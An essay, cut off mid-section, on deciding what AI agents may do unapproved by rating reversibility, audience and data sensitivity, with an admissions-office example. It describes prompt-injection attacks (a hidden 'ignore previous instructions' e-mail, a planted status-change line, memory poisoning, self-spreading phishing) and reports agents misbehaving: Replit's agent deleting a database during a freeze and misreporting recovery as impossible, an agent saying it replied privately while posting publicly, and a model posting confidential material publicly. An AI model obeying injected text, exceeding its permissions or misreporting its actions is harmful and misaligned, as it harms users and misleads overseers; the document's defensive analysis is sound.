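# Deciding how much an AI agent may do alone: reversibility, audience and data sensitivity

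## What is being granted, and the three criteria

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built around a large language model, that can take actions as well as answer questions. If connected to the right tools, it can send email, change records, run code or publish a web page. Whoever deploys an agent must decide which of these actions it may take alone and which need a person's approval first. Published schemes for deciding this differ in their details, but three criteria recur: whether anyone can undo the action, who receives or sees its result, and how sensitive the data is.

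### Agents, tool calls and principals

Researchers have no standard definition of "agent". Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the confusion to the 1970s and note that even leading developers stress different things. OpenAI's definition centres on accomplishing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic emphasises a language model that directs its own processes and tool use. A simpler definition is enough for deciding what to permit. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its Claude models, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions. Under that definition, an agent's tools show what it can do, and you don't first have to decide how clever or purposeful it is.

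An agent differs from a chatbot in that it works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, describes an agent as planning how to make progress, acting with the tools it has, observing the outcome, and repeating the process. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of an agent that files the receipts from a business trip by transcribing the photos, picking out the amounts and submitting the claims. When the expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may find that it lacks the figure for the cap and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive, which the employee never mentioned. The basic difficulty in writing permissions for agents is that the writer knows the task in advance but not the actions the agent will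 take.

A language model itself only produces text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how a host program shows the model a list of tool definitions, the model emits a structured request, and the host executes it and returns the result, which may shape the model's next step. The request, known as a tool call, consists of the tool's name and its arguments, which for an e-mail tool would be the recipient, subject and text. Because the host carries out the call, a rule or a person can stop it before execution, and most permission rules apply at this point. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and invoke them by itself. It also recommends, without strictly requiring it, that a human always be able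 to deny a call.

The principal is the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acts. Reid and colleagues add that people ultimately attribute the agent's actions to the principal. Surapani and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include everyone and everything in the chain from the human user through the organisation that runs the agent to the tools it uses. They do so because someone can hold a valid password without having authority for a particular act. A user may ask for something that the organisation forbids, and the agent's credentials may allow it anyway. This happens easily because agents often inherit the permissions of the account they run under, as *Responsible Agentic AI*, Stanford's guide for its staff and students, warns. If your account can open a folder, the agent may be able to open it too, even if the task doesn't involve that folder.

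### An assistant in an admissions office

Suppose that a university admissions office installs an assistant of this kind. The university is the principal, and admissions officers give the assistant its tasks on the university's behalf. Its tools allow six actions:

1. Search the public course catalogue.
2. Summarise an applicant's file for one officer.
3. Change an applicant's status in the database, for instance from "under review" to "offer".
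4. E-mail a decision to one applicant.
5. Publish a notice on the public website.
6. Delete the files of withdrawn applicants.

All of this is ordinary clerical work, and a new human clerk might do most of it in the first month. But an instruction as loose as "deal with the people who withdrew this week" could set off several of the six actions in a row, none of which an officer had named. The files also contain a lot of text from outside the university, such as personal statements and references.

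### Action-space and autonomy

People who say that an agent has "too much freedom" may mean either of two things. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority wrote for organisations that deploy agents, separates them clearly. The action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, and it depends on the agent's tools and on its permissions for those tools. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent can decide how to act towards a goal, and it depends on the agent's instructions and on how much humans are involved. The framework illustrates the difference with a software engineering agent:

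| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| Less autonomy | Sees lists of files but needs approval to read one; cannot write files or use the web | Browses the web, reads and modifies files, but only with approval at each step or by a fixed procedure |
| More autonomy | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a problem; cannot write or reach external systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and deploys the result by itself |

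The admissions office could therefore address its worries about deletion in two ways. It could remove the deletion tool, which shrinks the action-space, or keep the tool and require an officer to approve each use, which reduces autonomy. Removing the tool is the stronger protection, because a tired officer might approve a deletion without reading the request. An assistant with no deletion tool and no other route to the files cannot delete them, but it also cannot do the part of the job that requires deletion.

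*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) also treats autonomy and agency as separate axes, using "agency" for roughly what IMDA calls action-space. It points out that a new tool increases agency only if it expands what the system can accomplish for the task at hand. Counting tools is therefore a poor way to measure agency. IMDA's example of a very large action-space is an agent whose main tool is a computer with a browser, which lets it do anything a person could do by scrolling, clicking and typing.

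A permission consists of an action the agent can take and the conditions under which it may take that action without a person's approval. Organisations can set those conditions at several levels between constant approval and none, and they need these intermediate levels because both extremes work badly.

### Why not approve everything, or nothing?

The most cautious policy is to have a person approve every tool call. IMDA calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale, and usage data suggest that people do less of it as the work gets longer. In Anthropic's study, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic says one likely reason is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

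The people who keep approving prompts may not be reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure is weak evidence by itself, since most prompts presumably concern harmless commands. An experiment in the same article provides stronger evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work, and partway through each session the approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The share of dangerous commands that people blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, and the testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at stake, so real users may be more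 careful. But I doubt that explains the decline within a session, which looks like fatigue.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions now start with approval prompts bypassed. Requiring approval for every action can lead people to stop reviewing actions at all.

If no one has to approve an agent's actions, its ordinary mistakes take effect immediately. Stanford's examples are accidentally deleting or overwriting files, publishing drafts, sending messages to the wrong audience, and sharing restricted folders too widely. Agents can also do these things in bulk, so a misunderstanding that would lead a clerk to send one bad e-mail may lead an agent to send a whole batch.

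Prompt injection has no close equivalent among ordinary clerical errors. Anthropic defines prompt injections as malicious instructions hidden inside the content that an agent has to process. Its example is an e-mail that tells any agent reading the inbox to ignore its previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to an attacker. Such content is called untrusted input, meaning text or data that someone other than the principal could have written. In the admissions office, an applicant could put a line into a personal statement, in white type on a white page, telling any AI system that reads it to change the applicant's status to "offer". The officer who asked for a summary would not see the line. If the assistant obeyed, it would make the change with the university's credentials. Surapani and colleagues describe injection as a way round authorisation, in which untrusted content gains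 the authority of the human user.

How often injection attacks succeed depends heavily on the model. Trajectory Labs, a testing company commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each on the versions of two programming agents available in July 2026. With approvals switched off and no additional safeguards, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models at the time, and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies have since released newer models, and a test commissioned by one competitor is not the best basis for ranking the two. Even at the lower rate, some attacks succeed, and an attacker can usually try more than once.

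The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access. This advice is reasonable, but to follow it an organisation needs a way to tell which tasks are low-risk.

Some evidence suggests that sorting actions would be useful. From a sample of nearly a million tool calls, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. The estimate has weaknesses. Claude classified the calls, looking at each one in isolation, and nearly half came from software engineering, where saved versions make changes easy to undo. An admissions office may well have a higher share of irreversible actions. Still, if the true figure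 is close to 0.8%, a person who approves every call spends nearly all their attention on actions that someone could have reversed afterwards.

### Reversibility, audience and data sensitivity

Reversibility describes whether the effects of an action can be undone, who can undo them, and how much time, money or effort that takes. If the office can undo a mistake, it loses the time needed to notice and repair it, and nobody needs to have foreseen it. If it can't, the only chance to catch the mistake is before the action runs. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which are easy to reschedule, with one that sends e-mails to people outside the organisation.

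Many cases fall between these. A refund does not erase a wrong charge, but it may leave the customer in an acceptably equivalent position, which is usually called compensation. Some actions can be undone only for a limited time, called the undo window, such as the thirty days before a recycle bin empties. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) distinguishes reversibility from permission and from severity. An agent may be permitted to call a tool whose mistakes nobody can repair, and an action that someone can compensate for may still do serious harm before the compensation arrives. Undoing an action can also cause damage, as when restoring the saved copy of a file erases a colleague's later work.

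The audience of an action is the people and systems, other than the principal, that receive its result or can observe it. A small audience limits who is affected. It also makes mistakes easier to correct, because you can telephone one person who received the wrong letter but not everybody who read a web page. As Waghmare and Sufi observe, readers may remember a public message after it is deleted. The definition includes systems because data can reach outsiders even when nobody means to send a message. An agent that passes data to another company's service has given that company the data, and Stanford also warns about the logs and agent memory that third parties retain.

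Data sensitivity is how much harm would follow if someone disclosed or altered the data the agent handles. Stanford's list of sensitive data includes passport numbers, health information, passwords and student education records. An agent that has only ever read a public catalogue has no secrets to leak, whatever instructions it picks up. IMDA notes that agents can also wrongly modify data. A wrong grade in an applicant's record could lead to a rejection even if nobody outside the office ever saw it.

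An action can be high-risk on one criterion and low-risk on another. If a university canteen posts the wrong lunch menu online, anyone can see the mistake, but it harms nobody. A hospital can restore a deleted allergy record from a backup within the hour, before anyone outside notices, but a patient may have received the wrong drug in the meantime. The three criteria describe what happens if the agent goes wrong, not how likely that is, which depends on other things, such as how complex the task is.

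The admissions office first has to rate each of the six actions on each criterion and combine the ratings into a permission for each action. It then has to decide where an officer must still approve, and enforce these decisions by limiting the assistant's access, since a written policy does not stop a tool call. Calls that no person will review may need an automated check. Someone also has to watch for accumulation, because the assistant can delete four hundred applicants' files by repeating the same call that deletes one.

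## Rating whether an action can be undone

Waghmare and Sufi's November 2026 scale sorts tool calls into five classes, from R0 for calls that change nothing to R4 for calls that nobody can undo. Each class has a suggested default for how much the agent may do alone.

| Class | When it applies | Suggested default |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone |
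| R1, restorable | The principal can put the earlier state back exactly, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or draw on a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or open-ended effort; changes to access rights, passwords, availability or physical things also belong here | Ask for each action |
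| R4, irreversible | The call discloses something, destroys something for good, or has another effect that nobody can recall or make up for | Never act alone |

Under the last default, the agent can still carry out an R4 action if a person authorises it. This makes R3 and R4 hard to tell apart in practice, since a person decides each time in both. By default, the software that accompanies the scale asks a person about every call rated R2 or higher and leaves R0 and R1 calls to the permissions the agent's host program already applies. So the most important boundary is between R1, where what was changed can be restored, and R2, where it can only be compensated for.

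A call's class describes its effects when it works as requested, so a faulty tool is a separate problem. If a call has several effects, the worst one determines the class. The class depends on the arguments as well as the tool, because the same database tool can read one record or wipe a thousand. A rule may lower the class of a call if the arguments match a narrow form known to be harmless, but not just because they contain no alarming words. For example, a database query that begins with SELECT, the usual command for reading, can still trigger a function that changes something. Any call that the software doesn't recognise gets R4. All these rules are in place before the agent starts work, whereas the system POLAR computes a reversibility score for each call as it arrives.

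### What exact restoration takes

An action counts as R1 only if three things are true. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made just before the action. The principal must already be able to restore that state without another person's help. No outside party must have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log, which lists who changed what and when, may meet only the first condition.

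Say the admissions assistant changes an applicant's status from "under review" to "offer" by mistake. The office can fully undo this if the database keeps old values, any officer can reset the status, and nobody outside the office has seen the change. If the applicant's web page shows the new status within a minute, the office can still correct the database, but the applicant may already have seen the offer.

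An organisation can sometimes earn an R1 rating by saving a copy first. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, it must declare what it will save, how it will restore it and how long it will keep it, and the software must receive confirmation of the copy before the call runs. Without that confirmation, the call returns to its original class. A saved copy of a private file cannot justify a lower class for a payment, or for anything that discloses information. The rating also depends partly on the organisation's word, because the software doesn't make the backup and can't prove that it is complete or that no outsider saw the change.

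Deliberately sending content to outsiders is always R4, even if the sender can later delete the message. A change that only triggers a notification gets the class of the change itself. Waghmare and Sufi admit that this boundary needs clearer guidance. For example, if moving a meeting automatically notifies ten people, moving it back restores the calendar, but those people have still read the notice.

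### Why compensation is weaker than restoration

Database researchers have distinguished restoring from compensating since the 1980s, when they needed a way to abandon long transactions that had already taken partial effect. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) applies this work to agents and lists the ways compensation goes wrong.

The simplest problem with undoing an action is that something may be left over. In one example, an agent has 1,500 euros to book a trip. To save time, it books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel, and both bookings succeed. The total is over budget, so the agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. Every tool worked correctly, but the traveller has still paid for the flight and has no hotel.

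Compensation can also succeed without reversing the consequences of the original action. A supplier may act on an agent's offer before the agent withdraws it, and an applicant who receives a mistaken offer of a place might turn down another university before the mistake is corrected. The only general protection that Trofimov and Novikov find is to control in advance whether and when outsiders can see the effect.

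An agent may also compensate for an action that never happened. For example, it might try to pay an invoice and lose the connection before receiving confirmation. If the payment never went through and the agent immediately issues a refund, it gives money away. To avoid this, the agent can first check whether the payment went through, or use a refund tool that checks automatically. Many outside tools support neither option, so the agent may never learn what happened. Compensating for a call to a tool labelled "compensable" is therefore safe only when the outcome of the original call can be established.

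*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, April 2026) accepts compensation more readily and sorts actions into four classes. Idempotent actions, in the paper's usage, leave the outside world unchanged, like reading a file. Reversible actions have an exact inverse, as deleting a file undoes creating it. Compensable actions have no inverse but allow an acceptable repair, and irreversible actions allow none at any reasonable cost. These classes correspond roughly to R0, R1, R2 and R4. However, Zhai and colleagues class a sent e-mail as compensable because the agent can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi put it in R4 because the recipient has read it.

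Each choice suits its purpose. Zhai and colleagues study how an agent should adapt when its user changes the plan halfway through, and a second e-mail is enough to correct a dinner invitation with the wrong venue. R4 is the better default for deciding what an agent may send without asking, because a correction can't undo sending a medical record to the wrong person. Zhai and colleagues' definition of "reversible" also omits two of Waghmare and Sufi's three conditions: who has the authority to run the inverse, and who saw the result in the meantime.

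Zhai and colleagues go on to describe a whole task by its reversibility ratio:

ρ(T) = (number of idempotent and reversible tools) ÷ (number of all tools available for task T)

Of the admissions assistant's six actions, two only read and one, the status change, has an exact inverse, so on this scheme the ratio is 3/6, or 0.5. The paper states that an agent taking *n* steps should expect at least (1 − ρ) × *n* actions with unavoidable negative effects, which here would mean half of everything the assistant does. That follows only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. For an assistant that looks up courses all day and deletes files once a month, the share would be far below half. The share of irreversible tools can differ widely from the share of irreversible actions. Waghmare and Sufi put 21.5% of the tools they examined in R4, while Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions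 agents take are irreversible. These figures come from different tools and different judges, but a ratio of tools is clearly a poor guide to the number of risky calls.

The central theoretical result is that the reversibility of an agent's actions limits how far it can adapt to new instructions. If a new instruction conflicts with a reversible action, the agent has to carry out the inverse action. If the earlier action is only compensable, the conflict always involves some loss. If it is irreversible, the agent cannot fully satisfy the new instruction, however well it plans. The proof follows directly from the definitions, so the result is more a clear statement of the problem than a discovery. In practice, a better model won't help. The organisation has to change the tools, for instance by adding a cancellation function or moving the irreversible step to the end.

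Zhai and colleagues tested the idea on simulated event planning, travel booking and report publishing, mainly with the model DeepSeek-V3. The user changed the request soon after the agent had committed itself, for example by asking for an outdoor barbecue after the agent had sent out a proposal for an indoor dinner. The recommended method goes back to just before the earliest conflicting action, compensates from there and plans again. It scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality, about the same as starting over (3.17), and discarded 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for starting over.

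The results by ratio of reversible tools don't clearly confirm the theory. The method's score fell from 3.70 when every tool was reversible to 2.92 when only a quarter were. But the score of an agent that knew about the change from the start, and so had nothing to undo, also fell, from 3.89 to 3.36. Tasks with more irreversible tools seem to have been harder in any case. At the lowest ratio, an agent that undid nothing and carried on under the new instruction also scored 2.92. Compensation saved work compared with starting over, but on these tasks it didn't produce a better result than leaving the mistake in place. A language model did the scoring and none of the tools touched a real system, so I would not rely on the exact figures.

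### Labelling real tools

Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. They gave each tool a draft class and a reason for it.

| | R0 | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tools | 333 | 31 | 18 | 39 | 115 |
| Share of the registry | 62.1% | 5.8% | 3.4% | 7.3% | 21.5% |

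Most tools only read data. Of the 203 that change something, more than half are rated R4, and only 31 are rated R1, where the agent could act first and report afterwards.

To check the labels, Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools with help from an AI system. He declined to rate two for lack of evidence. Of the other 148, his ratings matched the registry for 75, or 50.7%, and were higher for 67 and lower for six. The match rate doesn't measure the registry's accuracy, because Sufi's own ratings aren't known to be correct. He is a co-author, so he was not an independent judge, and for 139 of the tools he approved the AI's proposed ratings in batches. At least one proposal was wrong. The AI suggested R0 for a browser search tool because it missed an option that writes the results to a file.

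The sample also understated agreement across the registry because it included every R1 and R2 tool, where disagreement was concentrated. The review kept 28 of 34 tools in R0 and 30 of 34 in R4. Weighting each class by its share of the registry would raise agreement to about 74%.

Of the 31 tools that the registry rated R1, or restorable, the review left one in R1 and moved fifteen to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Waghmare and Sufi trace the differences to assumptions about whether outsiders might be watching, who can carry out the recovery and whether to allow for possible failures. Nobody can settle those points by reading a tool's description, because they depend on where the tool runs and what the organisation has set up around it. An office that wants to let an agent act first and report later will probably have to check for itself whether each tool qualifies as R1.

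Tools often already come with labels. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog explains four yes-or-no hints that a server can attach to a tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating the call is harmless, and whether it reaches outside systems. If a tool has no hints, a client should assume that it may change things, destroy things, do further damage if repeated and reach outside systems. But a server can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files, so under the standard, clients should not trust hints unless they trust the server. The post recommends network controls or a sandbox for anyone who needs a guarantee.

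Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their own classes to see how much the two agree. Read-only tools became R0. Other tools became R4 if they reach outside systems, and the rest became R3 if destructive and R1 if not. No combination gives R2, because no hint indicates that a refund or cancellation exists. The two classifications differed for 118 of the 481 tools that could be compared. The class from the hints was higher for 85 of these and lower for 33.

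Many of those differences would never affect a user, because both classes lead to the same treatment. For 61 tools, the difference determines whether the agent asks for approval. Going by the hints, the agent would ask about 41 tools that don't need approval under the registry labels, and wouldn't ask about 20 that do. Ten tools had a read-only hint but were classed as R4 in the registry. The registry labels are still drafts, so some of these may be registry mistakes, but someone should check all ten before an agent uses them unsupervised.

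Few programs now act on hints about a tool's behavior, such as a marking that it is destructive, so better hints would not help much yet. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, examined 41 open-source programs that run agents with MCP tools. In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive did not change how the program handled an ordinary call under default settings. Programs that asked for approval did so with or without the marking, and the others ran the call without asking. Trofimov and Novikov surveyed 98,291 tools and found that the hints were widely used but too coarse for recovery. For example, a client can't learn from them whether a call that timed out took effect.

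### Testing whether undo works

Waghmare and Sufi also ran recovery procedures on small, artificial files, databases and web forms. They picked cases likely to cause trouble, so the results show that certain failures happen, but not how often.

The file tests undid an agent's edit by restoring a saved copy of the file. This works if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit. When a colleague had since edited another paragraph, restoring the whole file erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. A more careful procedure restored only files that nobody had changed since the agent's edit, so it kept both the colleague's paragraph and the agent's mistake. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current one, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When both had edited the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision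 to a person.

A recovery can do damage even when a check confirms that the file looks exactly as it did before the agent acted. For example, if an office restores Monday's copy of an applicant's file on Thursday, it loses whatever the officers added on Tuesday.

An undo command can fail even in Git, the program that most software developers use to keep a history of their files. The registry rated Git's commit command, which saves a new version, as R1, with a documented command for undoing it. The undo worked on an ordinary commit. It failed on a commit that completed a merge, the joining of two lines of work, because it restored the files but not the markers that show a merge is under way. The result was worse when another contributor had saved a version after the agent's. The undo command steps back one version from the latest, so it removed the contributor's commit from the history and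 left the agent's in place, although the contributor's file was still on the disk.

The tests on SQLite, a small database program, found a subtler problem. Creating a table and then deleting it normally leaves the database as it was. But if the table numbers its rows automatically, SQLite also creates an internal table to keep count, which remains, empty, after the deletion. This harmless leftover illustrates the difference between R1 and R2, because most people would accept the result as equivalent to the original database although it isn't identical. If someone had added a row to the new table in the meantime, deleting the table destroyed that row too, even though the database then matched its original state exactly. In a third test, the agent updated a row and then issued SQLite's rollback command, which had no effect because the tool had made the change permanent before returning.

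The last experiments tested whether an unfinished draft survives when its browser tab is closed and reopened. Plain text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and drafts in a rich-text editor were lost in all three. Drafts survived in every browser when the page saved the text on every keystroke. Safari ran in a different test set-up from the other two, so the browser may not explain the whole difference. Even so, the same "close tab" tool can be undone on some web pages and not on others. The registry rated it R3.

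An action isn't necessarily reversible just because it has an undo command. Someone has to check that the command restores everything that matters in that situation, that the right person can run it, and that it doesn't affect later work. An organisation can do this by testing the recovery on a copy of its own system before it permits the agent to take the action.

### The Replit deletion

An accident in July 2025 shows what can happen when nobody has checked whether an action can be undone. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted his live database during a "code and action freeze", when it was supposed to change nothing. By the agent's own account, reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes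 rogue during code freeze*, the lost records covered 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

Lemkin then asked the agent about getting the data back. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his post of 19 July, which says the agent told him that the rollback function did not cover databases, that recovery was impossible in this case and that it had destroyed every version. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote. Fortune also reports that he recovered the data, but says he did it manually. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes Replit's documentation, which listed "any database changes" among the things a rollback would reverse, so the agent had misstated a feature of the platform it was running on.

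Fortune reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options, though several headlines called the answer a lie. Nothing published shows which of Lemkin's two explanations is correct. The agent's later statements that it had "panicked" don't settle it either, because a language model asked to explain itself will produce a plausible explanation whatever the cause was.

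In this case the agent wrongly called the deletion irreversible. Before the deletion, that mistake would have been safe, leading at worst to an unnecessary question. Afterward it was dangerous, because an owner who believes the data is gone may stop looking for it while the backups expire. The opposite error would be worse, because an agent that wrongly believes a deletion can be undone has one less reason to stop. An agent's opinion of whether it can undo something is poor evidence, and the rating should be based on a recovery procedure that a person has tried.

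Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced an automatic separation between development databases, where programmers experiment, and production databases, which hold live data. According to Replit's current documentation, rolling back to one of the agent's checkpoints restores the code and the development database, but not production data. Replit keeps a continuous history of production data, for seven days by default, and anyone who can edit the database can return it to any second within that period. An owner can shorten the period to six hours or switch the history off, so a proper rating of the same deletion depends on these settings.

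Restoring a database also needs a rating. When you take a Replit production database back to Tuesday noon, the old data replaces the live data, and you can then go further back but not forward. Anything customers entered after Tuesday noon is lost unless a daily backup caught it. The documentation describes a read-only view of the old data, which lets people check that they have chosen the right moment. An agent that restores a database on its own initiative to repair a mistake it made could easily do more harm than the mistake did.

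### Do the ratings improve decisions?

Rating reversibility is meant to reduce the number of questions people have to answer and to make sure those questions are about the right actions. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on 2,158 recorded agent runs from two public benchmarks, one on prompt injection and the other on customer service. Without rerunning the agents, they counted the points at which different rules would have made an agent stop and ask.

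They compared their system with a much simpler rule of asking before every call that writes anything. Their system also checks the whole session. Once the agent has read any data, every call that could send data out counts as R4 unless its destination is on an approved list.

| Rule | Attack actions stopped, of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity calls | 9 | 1,087 |
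| Ask before every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility classes with session check | 29 | 1,904 |

Waghmare and Sufi's system stopped all 29 attacks, compared with 18 for the simple rule, and asked only nine more questions. All 11 additional catches depend on treating a web page fetch as a possible data leak. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web visits as ordinary reading, their system stopped 18 attacks, the same as the simple rule. I think counting fetches as possible leaks is right, because an agent can put a secret into the web address it requests, and the site's owner can then read it. But the gain comes from recognizing that data can escape this way, and the five grades of reversibility contributed little to it.

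The 29 cases are also a selection from the 47 runs in which injected instructions achieved their goal. The researchers could tie the success to a particular action only in those 29. Every recording came from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from early 2025.

More disappointingly, both rules would have interrupted people about 1.57 times per harmless run, so the more elaborate system saved them no work. Saving copies in advance, so that more calls would qualify as R1, removed only one of the 1,904 requests. This fits what happened in the review. Almost every action that changes something falls in R2 or above, where the default is to ask, so the five-class scale behaves much like "ask before every write". To get fewer questions, an organisation must either do the work to move its common actions into R1 or decide that some R2 actions are minor enough to allow within a budget.

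### The six actions in the admissions office

The ratings below are the class numbers, from 0 to 4, of the office's six actions. Each rating holds only under the conditions beside it.

| Action | Rating | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Search the course catalogue | 0 | The search changes nothing |
| Summarise a file for one officer | 0 | The summary appears only on that officer's screen |
| Change an applicant's status | 1 | The database keeps old values, officers can reset them, and applicants can't see the status until a letter goes out |
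| E-mail a decision to an applicant | 4 | None; the applicant may read it at once |
| Publish a notice on the website | 4 | None; anyone may read or copy it |
| Delete withdrawn applicants' files | 3 | The IT department keeps backups and can restore the files on request |

The rating for the status change is the most likely to be wrong. If the applicants' portal displays the status immediately, or if the word "offer" triggers an automatic e-mail, the cautious rating is 4. An officer can check this in ten minutes by changing a test applicant's status and watching what happens. The rating for deletion could go up or down. Without backups, it is 4. If officers can restore files themselves from a recycle bin, it could be 1 for as long as the bin keeps the files, provided no outsider is affected in the meantime.

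The e-mail and the web notice both get a 4, whatever they contain. A notice that the office closes early on Friday is as irreversible as a rejection letter sent to the wrong applicant, because people will have read either one before anyone corrects it.

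## Rating who receives or sees the result

A rejection letter sent to the wrong applicant and a wrong deadline on the website both score 4 for reversibility. But the deadline reaches more people, and the office can't ask each of them to ignore it. The audience can also determine which legal duties apply. For example, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets disclosure duties for AI systems that deal directly with people.

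### Stanford's deployment categories

Stanford's *Know Your Risks* sorts every AI agent into one of three categories by where it acts and whom it reaches. The university uses these categories alongside its low, moderate and high risk tiers.

| Category | Reach | Primary risk | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Output goes mainly to the person using the agent | Sensitive data leaves the university through prompts, attachments or context | Acceptable-use policy, training in data classification, approved tools, single sign-on, searches for unapproved software |
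| Internal workflow | The agent acts on the university's own data and systems, often with elevated access | Privileged actions go wrong at scale | Narrow credentials, sandboxing, human review, audit logs, periodic re-review |
| External-facing | Output goes to applicants, students, patients, donors or the public | Damage to reputation, legal claims and regulatory trouble | Telling people that they are dealing with AI, filtering output, continuous monitoring, a named person on call |

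A wider audience changes the kind of risk as well as its size. With an individual agent, the main worry is what the user puts in. Once outsiders receive the output, a made-up answer can create liability and a biased one can lead to a discrimination claim. Internal agents can cause legal trouble too, and Stanford mentions FERPA, the US law on student education records. Stanford also counts students as outsiders here, which seems right because a student may act on a wrong answer about financial aid just as a stranger would.

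These categories describe a whole system, but the admissions assistant fits two of them because its file summaries stay inside the office and its letters go to applicants. Rating each action makes more sense than treating everything the assistant does as external-facing, which would require the office to filter even the results of catalogue searches.

### How to count an audience

Audience ratings can use the same range as the ratings for reversibility:

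| Rating | Who receives or can see the result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Only the person who gave the task |
| 1 | Colleagues few enough to tell in person |
| 2 | A large internal group, or an internal page that many staff can read |
| 3 | Outsiders few enough to contact one by one |
| 4 | More outsiders than that, or readers whom nobody can list |

An organisation could reasonably draw these boundaries elsewhere, but they should reflect whether someone could tell every reader about a mistake and whether those readers belong to the organisation. The university as a whole is the principal, but most of its staff should not read an applicant's file, so every reader is counted except the officer who gave the assistant the task.

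The rating should start with the direct recipients, taken from the tool call rather than the officer's request, because the two can differ. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), a study of assistants with long-term memory, includes an attack e-mail that looks like a routine notice about record-keeping but contains an instruction to copy an outside address on all client correspondence. If the assistant stores this as a standing rule, a letter meant for one person will go to two, and the user may never notice the second address.

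The next step is to replace each group with its members. An address for "admissions staff" may reach twelve people, or sixty if somebody has added another department's list. A shared folder's potential readers are everyone with access, and their number is unknown if anyone with the link can open it. Membership changes, so the count should come from the mail or file system at the time of the call.

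The audience also includes people who can see the result without receiving it. Moving a meeting may send notifications, a software supplier may be able to read the logs, and a public code repository usually keeps old versions of a file after someone deletes it. An agent may also create a page for one reader on a service that is open to everybody. In April 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card (a safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview that the model had shown employees confidential information on web pages that people outside the company could also open. This happened in fewer than two in a million of the model's responses. Anthropic saw no malicious intent and has since added automated checks. In a separate case, an earlier version of the model prepared some code for an employee and posted it publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site, against the employee's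 intent.

The audience can also include other software agents. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tested agents that could search a user's mail, look up contacts and send messages. A single planted e-mail could lead an agent to send phishing links to everyone in the user's contact list. The agent's messages could also carry the e-mail's hidden instructions, so the attack could spread to the recipients' agents. The tests used the older models GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and newer ones may resist better. Agents that work together also share context and intermediate results, and IMDA warns that sensitive data can reach a less secure agent this way.

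A cautious rule is to count everyone the second agent can write to as part of the audience. Nearly all e-mail would be rated 4 if the rule covered every outsider with an AI assistant in their inbox. It works better for agents the organisation runs itself, because the organisation can look up their permissions.

An agent shouldn't be the one to count who will see its output. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks probing agents that had e-mail accounts and access to Discord, a chat service. One agent wrote that it would "reply silently via email only" while it was posting the reply in a public Discord channel. The researchers found that the agents did not reliably track who could see which channel. They set out to show that such failures happen and did not measure how often. Even so, an organisation should check a channel's settings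 to see who can read it, and ignore the agent's description.

### One paragraph, four audiences

Suppose that the assistant writes a paragraph telling applicants to send missing transcripts by 3 March, when the real deadline is 30 March.

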